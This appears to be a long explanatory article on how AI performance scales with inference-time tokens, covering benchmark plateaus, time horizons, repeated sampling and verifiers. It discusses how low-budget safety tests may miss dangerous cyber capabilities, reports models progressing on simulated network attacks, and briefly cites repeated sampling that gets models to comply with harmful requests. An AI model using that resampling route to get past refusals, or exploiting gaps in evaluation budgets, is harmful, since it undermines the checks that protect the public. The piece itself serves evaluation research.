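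One or two runs could change some of these verdicts. Each model had 60 FrontierMath runs in each feedback condition, so one extra success in the last doubling of the budget adds 1.7 points, or more than five points per tenfold increase. That is enough to change "flat" to "still rising". On SWE-Bench Pro, the same change takes two extra successes out of 500 runs. Opus 4.5 was still rising on that benchmark only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it, and chance seems the most likely reason.

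The team added two sets of cybersecurity results that AISI had collected earlier with much the same method. Ten models attempted 71 short security challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving at that limit. AISI says models solved about 8% of the challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At 100 million, three of the five were still making progress. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had stalled early, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the attack's 32 steps.

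### Plateaus that the test creates

A curve can flatten because the rules of the test prevent the model from using its full token budget. SWE-Bench Pro usually allows 50 to 250 turns, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a 50-turn run uses about 473,000 tokens on average. At that limit, raising the token budget from 1 million to 30 million would hardly change the score, and a chart would show a plateau caused by the turn limit rather than the model's ability.

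Time limits have the same effect. The median limit on TerminalBench is 15 minutes, and at 50 tokens per second a model can write at most 45,000 tokens in that time, even if its token budget is larger.

Poor handling of long contexts is harder to spot, because the model keeps working and using tokens. A run ends when the context window is full unless the scaffold can clear space. If the scaffold does this by summarising, each summary can drop or distort details, and later summaries carry those errors forward. A model that has lost an earlier result may use millions of tokens finding it again.

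*CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) shortens a model's session history only by cutting or dropping text, never by rewording it, and starts every pass from the original so that distortions can't build up. On KernelBench, where the model writes fast programs for graphics chips, the programs ran 2.23 times as fast as the reference after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400, so the second 200 steps added slightly more speed than the first. With this method, performance kept rising in sessions of more than a million tokens, and the cost fell by up to half. Other curves may not straighten in the same way, because on this task running the program shows at once whether a change helped, and a speed-up has no maximum like the 100% on a test.

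McFadyen and colleagues avoided the crudest of these problems by setting no limit on turns and repeating any run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes. But they stopped any command that ran for more than three minutes, which could matter for a long calculation, and they relied on summaries of the kind Dettmers avoids.

The rule that ended a run when the model kept repeating its answer probably had the largest effect. On four of the five benchmarks, 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback ended this way. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a sizeable share, about a third, ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, no run without feedback reached its cap of 10 million tokens. Most of that long flat line therefore covers a range in which the runs had already ended. The plateau is real for this scaffold, since the models had stopped producing new answers, but a scaffold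 that had them consult medical literature would have given them something else to do with the remaining tokens.

Readers of published scores can rarely check for any of this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, mostly company announcements, research papers and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 69% of the sources, no time limit in 77% and no limit on turns in 93%.

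### Why the plateau moves

Where a curve flattens depends largely on how long the tasks are. For 289 software and security tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

If that holds, scores on a benchmark whose longest task takes an hour should flatten after some millions of tokens, because a larger budget would not bring any more tasks within range. Scores should keep rising smoothly on a benchmark with tasks of every length up to several weeks, since each increase in budget makes longer tasks solvable. AISI has tested the relationship only in these two fields, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

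A model must also be able to do the longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that, for short tasks, a model's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's would. Past some length the model struggles, and each further increase in length takes more and more compute until performance levels off. A more capable model follows the same curve, but its cost stays proportional up to longer tasks. The paper's figure uses invented data, so the shape of the curve is a hypothesis. METR (2026) draws similar curves for agents, which flatten sooner than people's. It considers this accurate for most tasks today but says it could change.

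McFadyen and colleagues' results for individual tasks fit the sketch. They separated a newer model's advantage into reach (how many tasks it can solve in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs to solve them). Reach grew on all six benchmarks they could analyse, and mostly on the harder tasks in three of them. Reliability grew on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved clearly on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So the newer models' advantage at large budgets came mainly from solving tasks that older models couldn't, which would move a plateau to a larger budget.

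However, AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

The largest budget with reported gains comes from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. That budget is 100 times the cap on TerminalBench. Some tasks therefore still benefit from budgets of that size, but a single result at one budget is little evidence of how steeply performance was rising there.

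### A plateau in every release period

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) analyzes published test results and reaches a less optimistic conclusion about large budgets. Ruiloba Portilla examined whether extra thinking could undermine rules based on training compute. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The ban would achieve little if a small model could match a large one by thinking longer.

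The data come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which publishes each model's score and the number of tokens it used. Ruiloba Portilla used results from four tests: the expert science questions of GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by token count, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and joined the averages into a curve. Ruiloba Portilla also drew separate curves for models grouped by the half-year of their release and by Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.

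In every half-year, the curve rose and then levelled off, and the models that used the most tokens often did not score highest. Later curves were higher. Their best scores also tended to occur at higher token counts, except on the long-document test. The steepness of the rise showed no consistent trend.

In the comparison of training compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Ruiloba Portilla's own token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, give a ratio of only 14. Both ratios fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated for Epoch AI, and both depend on guesses about how much compute companies used in training.

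Ruiloba Portilla presents these findings as weakening Ord's worry that a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^27. Only the plateau weakens it. If small models stop improving early, they can't use the 10,000-fold increase in thinking that Ord's example requires. The exchange rate is almost the same as the one implied by Ord's rule of thumb, which counts a tenfold increase in thinking as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By that rule, matching one tenfold increase in training takes about 1.4 tenfold increases in thinking.

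The plateau in these data is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curves compare different models. Suppose a strong model scores 90% with a million tokens, and a weak but verbose one scores 60% with a million and 70% with three million. A chart of the best results would fall from 90% to 70%, even though the weak model improved with more tokens and nobody tried the strong one with three million. Averaging the ten best results in each token band has a similar problem, because the ten best of a hundred will look better than the ten best of twelve, and the bands with the most tokens probably contain the fewest results. Ruiloba Portilla names scarce data as the main limitation.

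One part of the analysis does follow the same model at different budgets. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and the larger took about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at different effort settings. The larger model scored higher at every level of token use. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same increase in tokens, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more from extra tokens on the harder tests. This supports the idea that training determines how much a model can benefit from thinking, although the evidence comes from one pair of models at two or three settings each.

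### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies mostly measure different parts of the curve. Ruiloba Portilla's data have one row for each model on each test, so the token counts are probably totals for the whole test. If so, 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, is about 8,000 per question. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 5 million tokens for a single question and up to 30 million for a single software task. Ruiloba Portilla's counts also cover only what the model wrote, unlike those of McFadyen and colleagues.

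The tests differ too. The steady gains in the AISI study came mostly from tests in which the model acts, sees what happened and tries again. None of Ruiloba Portilla's four tests works that way, and three of them consist of questions that a model can answer in one go. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with a way to pick out good answers, whereas McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer a model produced along the way.

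McFadyen and colleagues and Ruiloba Portilla largely agree on Humanity's Last Exam, the one test they share. McFadyen and colleagues found that most models' scores flattened before 5 million tokens when the models weren't told whether they were right. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores flattened, but at larger budgets for newer models. So plateaus exist on question-and-answer tests and have been moving to larger budgets. Nobody has yet found a plateau for newer models on TerminalBench or the short security challenges. The claim that returns end in every period is therefore fair for the four tests but too broad for AI models in general.

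### Thinking beyond the lengths seen in training

Neither study explains why a given model plateaus where it does. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) suggests that the cause may lie in training. During reinforcement learning, a model practises each task with a limited amount of compute, such as a maximum chain-of-thought length. Some models improve with more compute only up to that limit, while others keep improving past it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

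Tillman adjusts the definition so that one outlier task can't distort it. N is the amount of compute per task such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used N or less. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance still rises when a task gets more than N.

Two numbers describe how well this works. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier part of the curve would predict:

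S(C) = f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)]

S(C) is the model's measured score with compute C, f is a curve fitted to its scores at budgets up to N, and p is the slope.

Suppose a model trained with N = 100,000 tokens scores 60% at that length, and its score had been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. That trend predicts 70% at 1 million tokens. If the model scores 65%, it has gained half of the predicted 10 points, so p = 0.5. If its score stops rising at 2 million tokens, its ceiling is 2 million / 100,000 = 20. A model that gains nothing past 100,000 tokens has a ceiling of 1 and a slope of 0.

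With p = 0.5, each tenfold increase in tokens adds only 5 points, so gaining 10 points takes a hundred times as many tokens, compared with ten times on the original line. A model could therefore have a very high ceiling, which Tillman thinks might sometimes be 1,000 or even a million, and still be too expensive to push far beyond N.

Tillman believes there is "pretty good evidence" that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had no compute extrapolation, and that companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps just in some domains. Outsiders can't confirm this directly, because companies don't disclose how much compute they spend per task in training. Tillman also cites this lack of disclosure to explain why few people have noticed the distinction.

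The AISI results are consistent with the idea but don't prove it. On FrontierMath, the 2025 models Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped gaining early, while later models mostly kept gaining for longer. This could be because companies learned to extrapolate in between, or because they trained the later models on longer tasks, which would raise N without any extrapolation. MirrorCode is stronger evidence for extrapolation. Spending a billion tokens on each of many training tasks would be very expensive, so a model that still makes progress at that budget has probably gone far beyond its N.

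Compaction may explain how it could do so. When the scaffold clears the context every 130,000 tokens or so, the model works through a series of sessions, each of familiar length, and has to learn only how to leave good notes for the next one. This would also explain why the way a scaffold shortens its history matters so much, and it fits Tillman's expectation that better context management and teams of agents will raise both the ceiling and the slope. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in areas like mathematics and security, where a model can detect small steps forward.

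### What would settle it

A convincing test for a plateau would give one model larger and larger budgets until a tenfold increase no longer improved its performance. Some of the tasks would have to take people weeks, because performance on short tasks alone levels off once there is nothing harder to solve. The researchers would report how each run ended and repeat the test with at least two scaffolds that handle long contexts differently. If the plateau shifted with the scaffold, it would not be a property of the model itself.

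Testing compute extrapolation also requires knowing N, the token limit used in training. Companies could publish it for their own models. Researchers could also train an open model with a deliberately low limit, such as 10,000 tokens per task, and then measure its performance at 100,000 and a million. But a small model might extrapolate worse than a large one, so a negative result would be weak evidence about the leading companies' models.

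Cost is the main obstacle to testing at larger budgets. If every run in the AISI team's main experiment had used its full budget, the total would have been about 330 billion tokens, and a tenfold larger budget would bring it to 3.3 trillion. AISI is therefore working on ways to predict performance at large budgets from cheaper runs. It also wants to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by finding the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve new tasks.

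## How the choice of measure changes the apparent returns

A percentage score can't rise above 100, so any curve that plots one must eventually flatten, however well the model uses its tokens. The length of task a model can finish has no such ceiling. Part of the flattening in the o1 chart, or in the sweep by McFadyen and colleagues, may therefore come from the measure rather than the model.

### One improvement on three scales

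*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Zachary Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The second wants the agent to finish the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. As models improve, the first engineer sees less and less difference between them, while the second keeps benefiting.

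Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which have to succeed, and each step fails independently with probability ε. The agent finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task it finishes with probability q has this many steps:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that task ten times longer. The third column below gives reliability in "nines", −log10(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

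| Chance of error per step | Success on a 100-step task | Nines | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.2 | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 1.0 | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 2.0 | 6,931 steps |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 3.0 | 69,314 steps |

Suppose also that each row takes ten times the compute of the row above. In percentage points, the gains are 54, 8.5 and 0.9, which looks like a plateau. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about one nine, which is a logarithmic rise. Task length grows as fast as compute, so by that measure returns don't diminish.

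Real agents can notice and repair a failed step, so their curves won't follow this arithmetic exactly. Scores on a measure without a ceiling can also flatten. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Jones's Elo ratings levelled off as search increased, and that extra thinking has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizons.

The right scale depends on the use. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so extra engine strength is worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat people. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes an opposite case, in which going from 95% to 100% reliability is worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

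### Time horizons at two budgets

To estimate a model's time horizon, researchers measure or estimate how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts its success rate from the time people need. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success. It is an average over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

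In July 2026 AISI reported how the 80% horizon changes with the token budget on its cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a test system. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Suppose the horizon H grows as a power of the budget B:

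H = c·B^k

Using 20 times the tokens made the horizon seven times longer. If the horizon grows in proportion to tokens^k, then k = log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65, and a horizon ten times longer would take 10^(1/0.65), or about 35 times the tokens. For the model whose horizon went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, k is 0.60 and a horizon ten times longer would take about 47 times the tokens.

These figures fit Ord's remark that a tenfold longer horizon takes much more than ten times the compute. In Ord's own example, GPT-5 needed about 24 times the money to go from 45-minute tasks to two-hour tasks, far more than the roughly 4.5 times that k = 0.65 implies. But Redwood Research's analysis showed that Ord's method overstates the cost of the longer tasks.

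Returns therefore diminish on this scale too, but more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. With k at 0.65, each tenfold increase in the budget reduces the gain from one more token to 45% of its earlier value, compared with 10% on a logarithmic curve. Tokens per hour of human work still rise about threefold between AISI's two budgets.

### How far to trust the exponent

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the longest task in the suite is 12 hours and that only six are eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the data.

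The two-hour figure is also puzzling because, in the May tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. A two-hour horizon at that limit probably reflects failures on shorter tasks, which suggests that how long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to its difficulty in this suite.

The token counts are limits, and many runs stop well short of them. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run under a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If average token use rose only eightfold when the limit rose twentyfold, k would be about 0.94, and a horizon ten times longer would take about 12 times the tokens.

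Another choice shifts k in the opposite direction. AISI calculated horizons from "token-censored" success rates, which count a run as a failure at 2.5 million tokens if it hadn't succeeded by then. METR warns in its note that a long run cut off early is equivalent to a run with a small budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens would probably hurry and do better at that limit, so the gain from a larger budget would be smaller.

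In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error largely cancels out of k, because it multiplies both horizons by about the same amount.

But equal multiples of a horizon aren't always equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If cybersecurity tasks behave the same way, AISI's range of 2 to 14 hours is outside the flat stretch.

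The strongest evidence against a general k of 0.65 comes from software. When METR (2026) raised Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in February, using Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, its time horizon barely changed. At k = 0.65, it would have grown about 2.5 times. AISI itself cites METR's results as a sign that the gains may not extend to all software tasks. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

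### How fast the frontier appears to move

The token budget also affects estimates of progress over time. In February, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In July, it found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If that applied to the 4.7-month figure, the doubling time would fall to 2.9 months, and horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. The two estimates cover different periods, so this calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be.

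Other choices in the analysis matter less. AISI's 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

AISI needed the low limit because without it the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. METR similarly considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its task suite. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

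### Human time and the tokens a task needs

AISI compared the time humans take on each task with the fewest tokens the task needed, and found that the 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks follow a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. This most naturally means that tokens rise as human time to that power, so a task that takes humans ten times longer needs five to ten times the tokens. Long tasks would then need no more tokens per hour of human time than short ones, and perhaps fewer, which is hard to reconcile with the horizon results.

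AISI's own rough guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week doesn't fit this reading either. From a minute to an hour, time rises 60-fold and tokens rise about a thousandfold, so the exponent is about 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, it is about 1.9. If a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens and the exponent were 1.0, a week-long task would need only 12 million tokens.

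The fit improves if human time rises as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0, rather than the reverse. Tokens would then rise as time to the power 1.0 to 1.4, so a task ten times longer would need 10 to 27 times the tokens. The bottom of AISI's range would also be close to the 0.65 from the horizons. An exponent of 1.4 is still below 1.7, but "thousands" and "millions" are loose terms. For example, 9,000 tokens for a minute and 2 million for an hour would give an exponent of 1.3. AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming, so the direction of the relationship remains a guess.

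One reason to expect an exponent above 1 for short tasks is that an agent rereads its whole history at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 10 turns use 55,000 tokens in total and 100 turns use about 5 million, or about 90 times as many. Once the scaffold starts to shorten the history, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

The chart also leaves out every task that no model solved within the testers' limits. Those tasks probably include many of the ones that need the most tokens, so the true rise in tokens may be steeper than the fitted one.

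### Brown's proposals for benchmarks and safety tests

Brown wants companies to stop publishing a single score for each benchmark. In a conversation published by The Transcript Desk, he said single scores made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not once chain-of-thought prompting let models score higher by writing more. He would plot scores against tokens, cost or time, and credits ARC Prize with adopting such charts early. ARC Prize's reason is that developers can "buy" extra accuracy by combining methods that use more compute.

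The choice of horizontal axis also affects the apparent returns. Token counts are hard to compare across companies because one company's tokens may cost several times as much as another's, while a chart of cost goes out of date whenever prices change. According to METR's note, the total cost should include every expense, such as running the experiments that an agent orders.

Brown applies the same argument to safety. Before release, developers test whether a model could help carry out a cyber, nuclear or biological attack. According to the slides for Brown's Stanford lecture, these tests typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million, or 100,000 times as much. A low-budget test could therefore clear a model that becomes dangerous at a higher budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach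 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a safety threshold.

A threshold would therefore have to include a budget. For example, the rule might be that a model must not complete a certain attack more than 10% of the time at any cost up to $10 million. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed updating developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. The Stanford slides also suggest that evaluators project results to larger budgets. Brown also sees expensive tests as an early warning, because something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

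### Objections to testing at large budgets

No single budget is the natural choice. Ten million dollars is a reasonable guess for a state, but a criminal group or a curious student would spend far less. METR's note describes a measure that doesn't require choosing a budget, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as people given the same money. In a safety test, that would be roughly the budget above which an attacker would do better to hire experts. The expenditure horizon is undefined if the agent does better than people at every sum.

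The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March tests, suggests measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a business, but an attacker with $10 million may not care about efficiency.

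Cost is a stronger objection. A suite of 107 tasks with five runs each would cost about $5,000 per model at AISI's average of $10 a run, which any large developer can afford. At $10 million a run, the same suite would cost more than $5 billion.

Evaluators therefore have to predict the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks new models would solve, and those are the tasks a safety test most needs to catch. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the compute for single long runs.

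Extending a straight line from the cheap runs to a $10 million budget doesn't work. A rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million is about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the line would pass 100% within four more tenfold increases, and going from $10 to $10 million takes six. The curve has to bend somewhere, and the cheap runs don't show where.

Long runs also delay the results, as Brown concedes. By the end of a year-long test, the developer would have replaced the tested model several times. Spending more money can't remove this delay unless the work can be split among several agents.

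Extra thinking doesn't always raise the score. The coding benchmark FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, tests whether a program's maintainers would accept a model's changes to it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, ran each model five times at every reasoning setting and published the score from its best setting, which isn't always the one with the most reasoning. For version 1.1, the tracking site LLM Reference lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first, with a score of 54.6 at medium effort.

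The scoring rules may explain this. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on, and these requirements can include limits on which files the model changes. A model that works longer has more chances to change something it should have left alone.

FrontierCode is still a weak argument against plotting curves. On the 50 hardest tasks, Fable 5's score nearly tripled between low and maximum effort. A single best score doesn't show that rise, the lack of one elsewhere, or how many tokens a model used. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on those tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, but GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens.

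### Separating the ceiling from the model

An experiment with ever larger budgets and tasks that take people weeks would locate a plateau. If the testers measured time horizons, it could also show whether the returns themselves diminish. The budgets might run from 2.5 million to 2.5 billion tokens. Each model would know its budget in advance, and the testers would record how many tokens it actually used.

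If k stayed near 0.65 over that whole range, most of the flattening on percentage tests would come from the ceiling on scores, and longer tasks would keep getting more expensive at a steady rate. If k fell towards zero, as METR's result for Opus 4.5 may indicate, the model itself would have reached a limit. The same runs would show whether AISI's exponent rises or falls, since they would include the long, expensive tasks missing from the current data.

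## Why it matters whether an answer can be checked

In many of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. If it fails 99 times and then finds the flag, it has solved the task, and the flag shows which attempt succeeded. If a model writes 100 answers to a medical question, one of them may be excellent, but there is no flag to identify it, so someone still has to pick it out.

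### The price of one solution

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 459 give 99%. If a verifier checks each attempt and the model stops at the first success, it needs 1/p attempts on average, or 100. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a solution is c/p, so at a dollar per attempt, a solution costs $100 on average.

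That price stays the same however many attempts have failed, because the next one still has a 1% chance of success. Across a thousand such problems, the first thousand dollars buys about ten solutions, and later solutions also cost about $100 each. In this simplest case, returns measured in solutions per dollar don't diminish.

The formula assumes checking is free. If a check costs v, the price becomes (c + v)/p. A test suite adds almost nothing, but an expert who charges $200 to read each answer raises the price from $100 to $20,100.

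It also assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes. Suppose only one attempt in a thousand is right, and the verifier accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. More attempts don't improve that figure. The verifier has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer.

### Why a whole test improves more slowly

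A benchmark mixes problems that a model nearly always solves with others that it almost never solves. The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a model solves 10% of the problems with one attempt each. In the first, its chance of success is 10% on every problem. In the second, its chance varies between problems, following a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5, and is often close to zero.

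| Attempts per problem | Solved, if every chance is 10% | Solved, if the chances vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 93% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

When the chance of success varies between problems, early attempts solve the easy ones and leave the hard ones. A problem still unsolved after 100 attempts has, on average, about a 0.5% chance on the next, so the next solution takes about 210 attempts, compared with ten for the first ones. Between 1 and 100 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 35 percentage points to the share of problems solved, which is a logarithmic rise.

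Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens. Earlier experiments had found that the average success rate over k attempts follows a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Once the success rate is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. The power law was puzzling because the chance that every attempt at a single problem fails drops exponentially, which is much faster. The team checked this on 128 problems from the MATH test, using answers from Pythia, a family of small open models. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average across problems followed the power law.

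They proved that the two fit together only if very hard problems are common enough. For small p, the share of problems with a success chance near p has to be proportional to p^(b − 1). In the invented benchmark with varying chances, b is 0.5, so making ten times as many attempts leaves about a third of the unsolved problems unsolved. If b were 1, it would leave a tenth.

The theory also explains an exception in tests of repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. The curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average decline.

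An evaluator can use this to forecast returns by estimating how p varies and calculating the rest of the curve. On synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues got the same accuracy this way with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. But the forecast has to assume something about the problems the model has never solved, because after a thousand failures an evaluator can't tell whether the model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem or no chance.

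### Finding the right answer among thousands

Repeated sampling depends on what Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, and precision is how reliably someone can pick out that attempt.

When a test suite can pick out a correct attempt, a model solves every problem for which it produces one. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. But the tests were imperfect, and for 11.3% of the problems they could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, another set of problems, the tests rejected some correct solutions on 35 of 122 problems.

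MATH has no such tests. When Bradley Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama 3 8B from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried three ways of choosing a final answer: a majority vote, a second model trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by those scores. The best accuracy rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 attempts, even the best method chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems the model had solved at least once.

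Majority voting raised Minerva's score on MATH by almost 17 points, but the gains soon leveled off. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports that voting over 64 samples already gave 97% of the accuracy reached with many more.

Voting works because a problem has many possible wrong answers and few right ones. Suppose the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts. If the other 70% are spread over many different wrong answers, the right one wins almost any large vote. But if one tempting wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, it wins instead, and a larger vote makes that more certain. The samples all come from the same model, so they share its systematic errors. Extra samples only help identify the model's most common answer, which is usually clear after a few dozen.

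Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. A mid-sized Minerva model reached the right final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH problems. The researchers read a sample of the cases where only one attempt was right and the vote had failed, and found that in about 30% of them the model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. After correcting for this, they estimated coverage at above 68%.

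A trained scorer can do better than a vote, as OpenAI's did when it chose among o1's answers to the AIME. The scorer also had more samples to choose from than the vote did, but the *Large Language Monkeys* result suggests that extra samples alone would have added little. Contest mathematics is a favourable case, though, because developers can train a scorer on many problems with known answers.

### Spending more where it helps

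A verifier also lets a model use compute differently on easy and hard problems. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested this with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems. They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries. They then used half of the problems to find the best method for each level and applied those methods to the other half.

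The model did best on easy problems by repeatedly revising one answer, while harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. When the method was matched to the difficulty level, 64 samples did better than 256 independent samples with a verifier picking the best. This fourfold reduction doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to judge difficulty, which is eight times the largest number in the comparison. Matching the method to the problem would save compute in practice only if there were a less compute-intensive way to estimate difficulty.

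No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems, so Snell and colleagues concluded that more pre-training was the better use of compute there. On easier problems, extra thinking let the model outperform one about 14 times larger, provided it didn't have to answer too many questions.

They also found that, on the easy problems, a search that used an imperfect verifier to score each step of the reasoning got worse as its budget grew, because it found solutions that scored well but were wrong. Some ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Without a verifier, the revising model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so the team had to use a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions.

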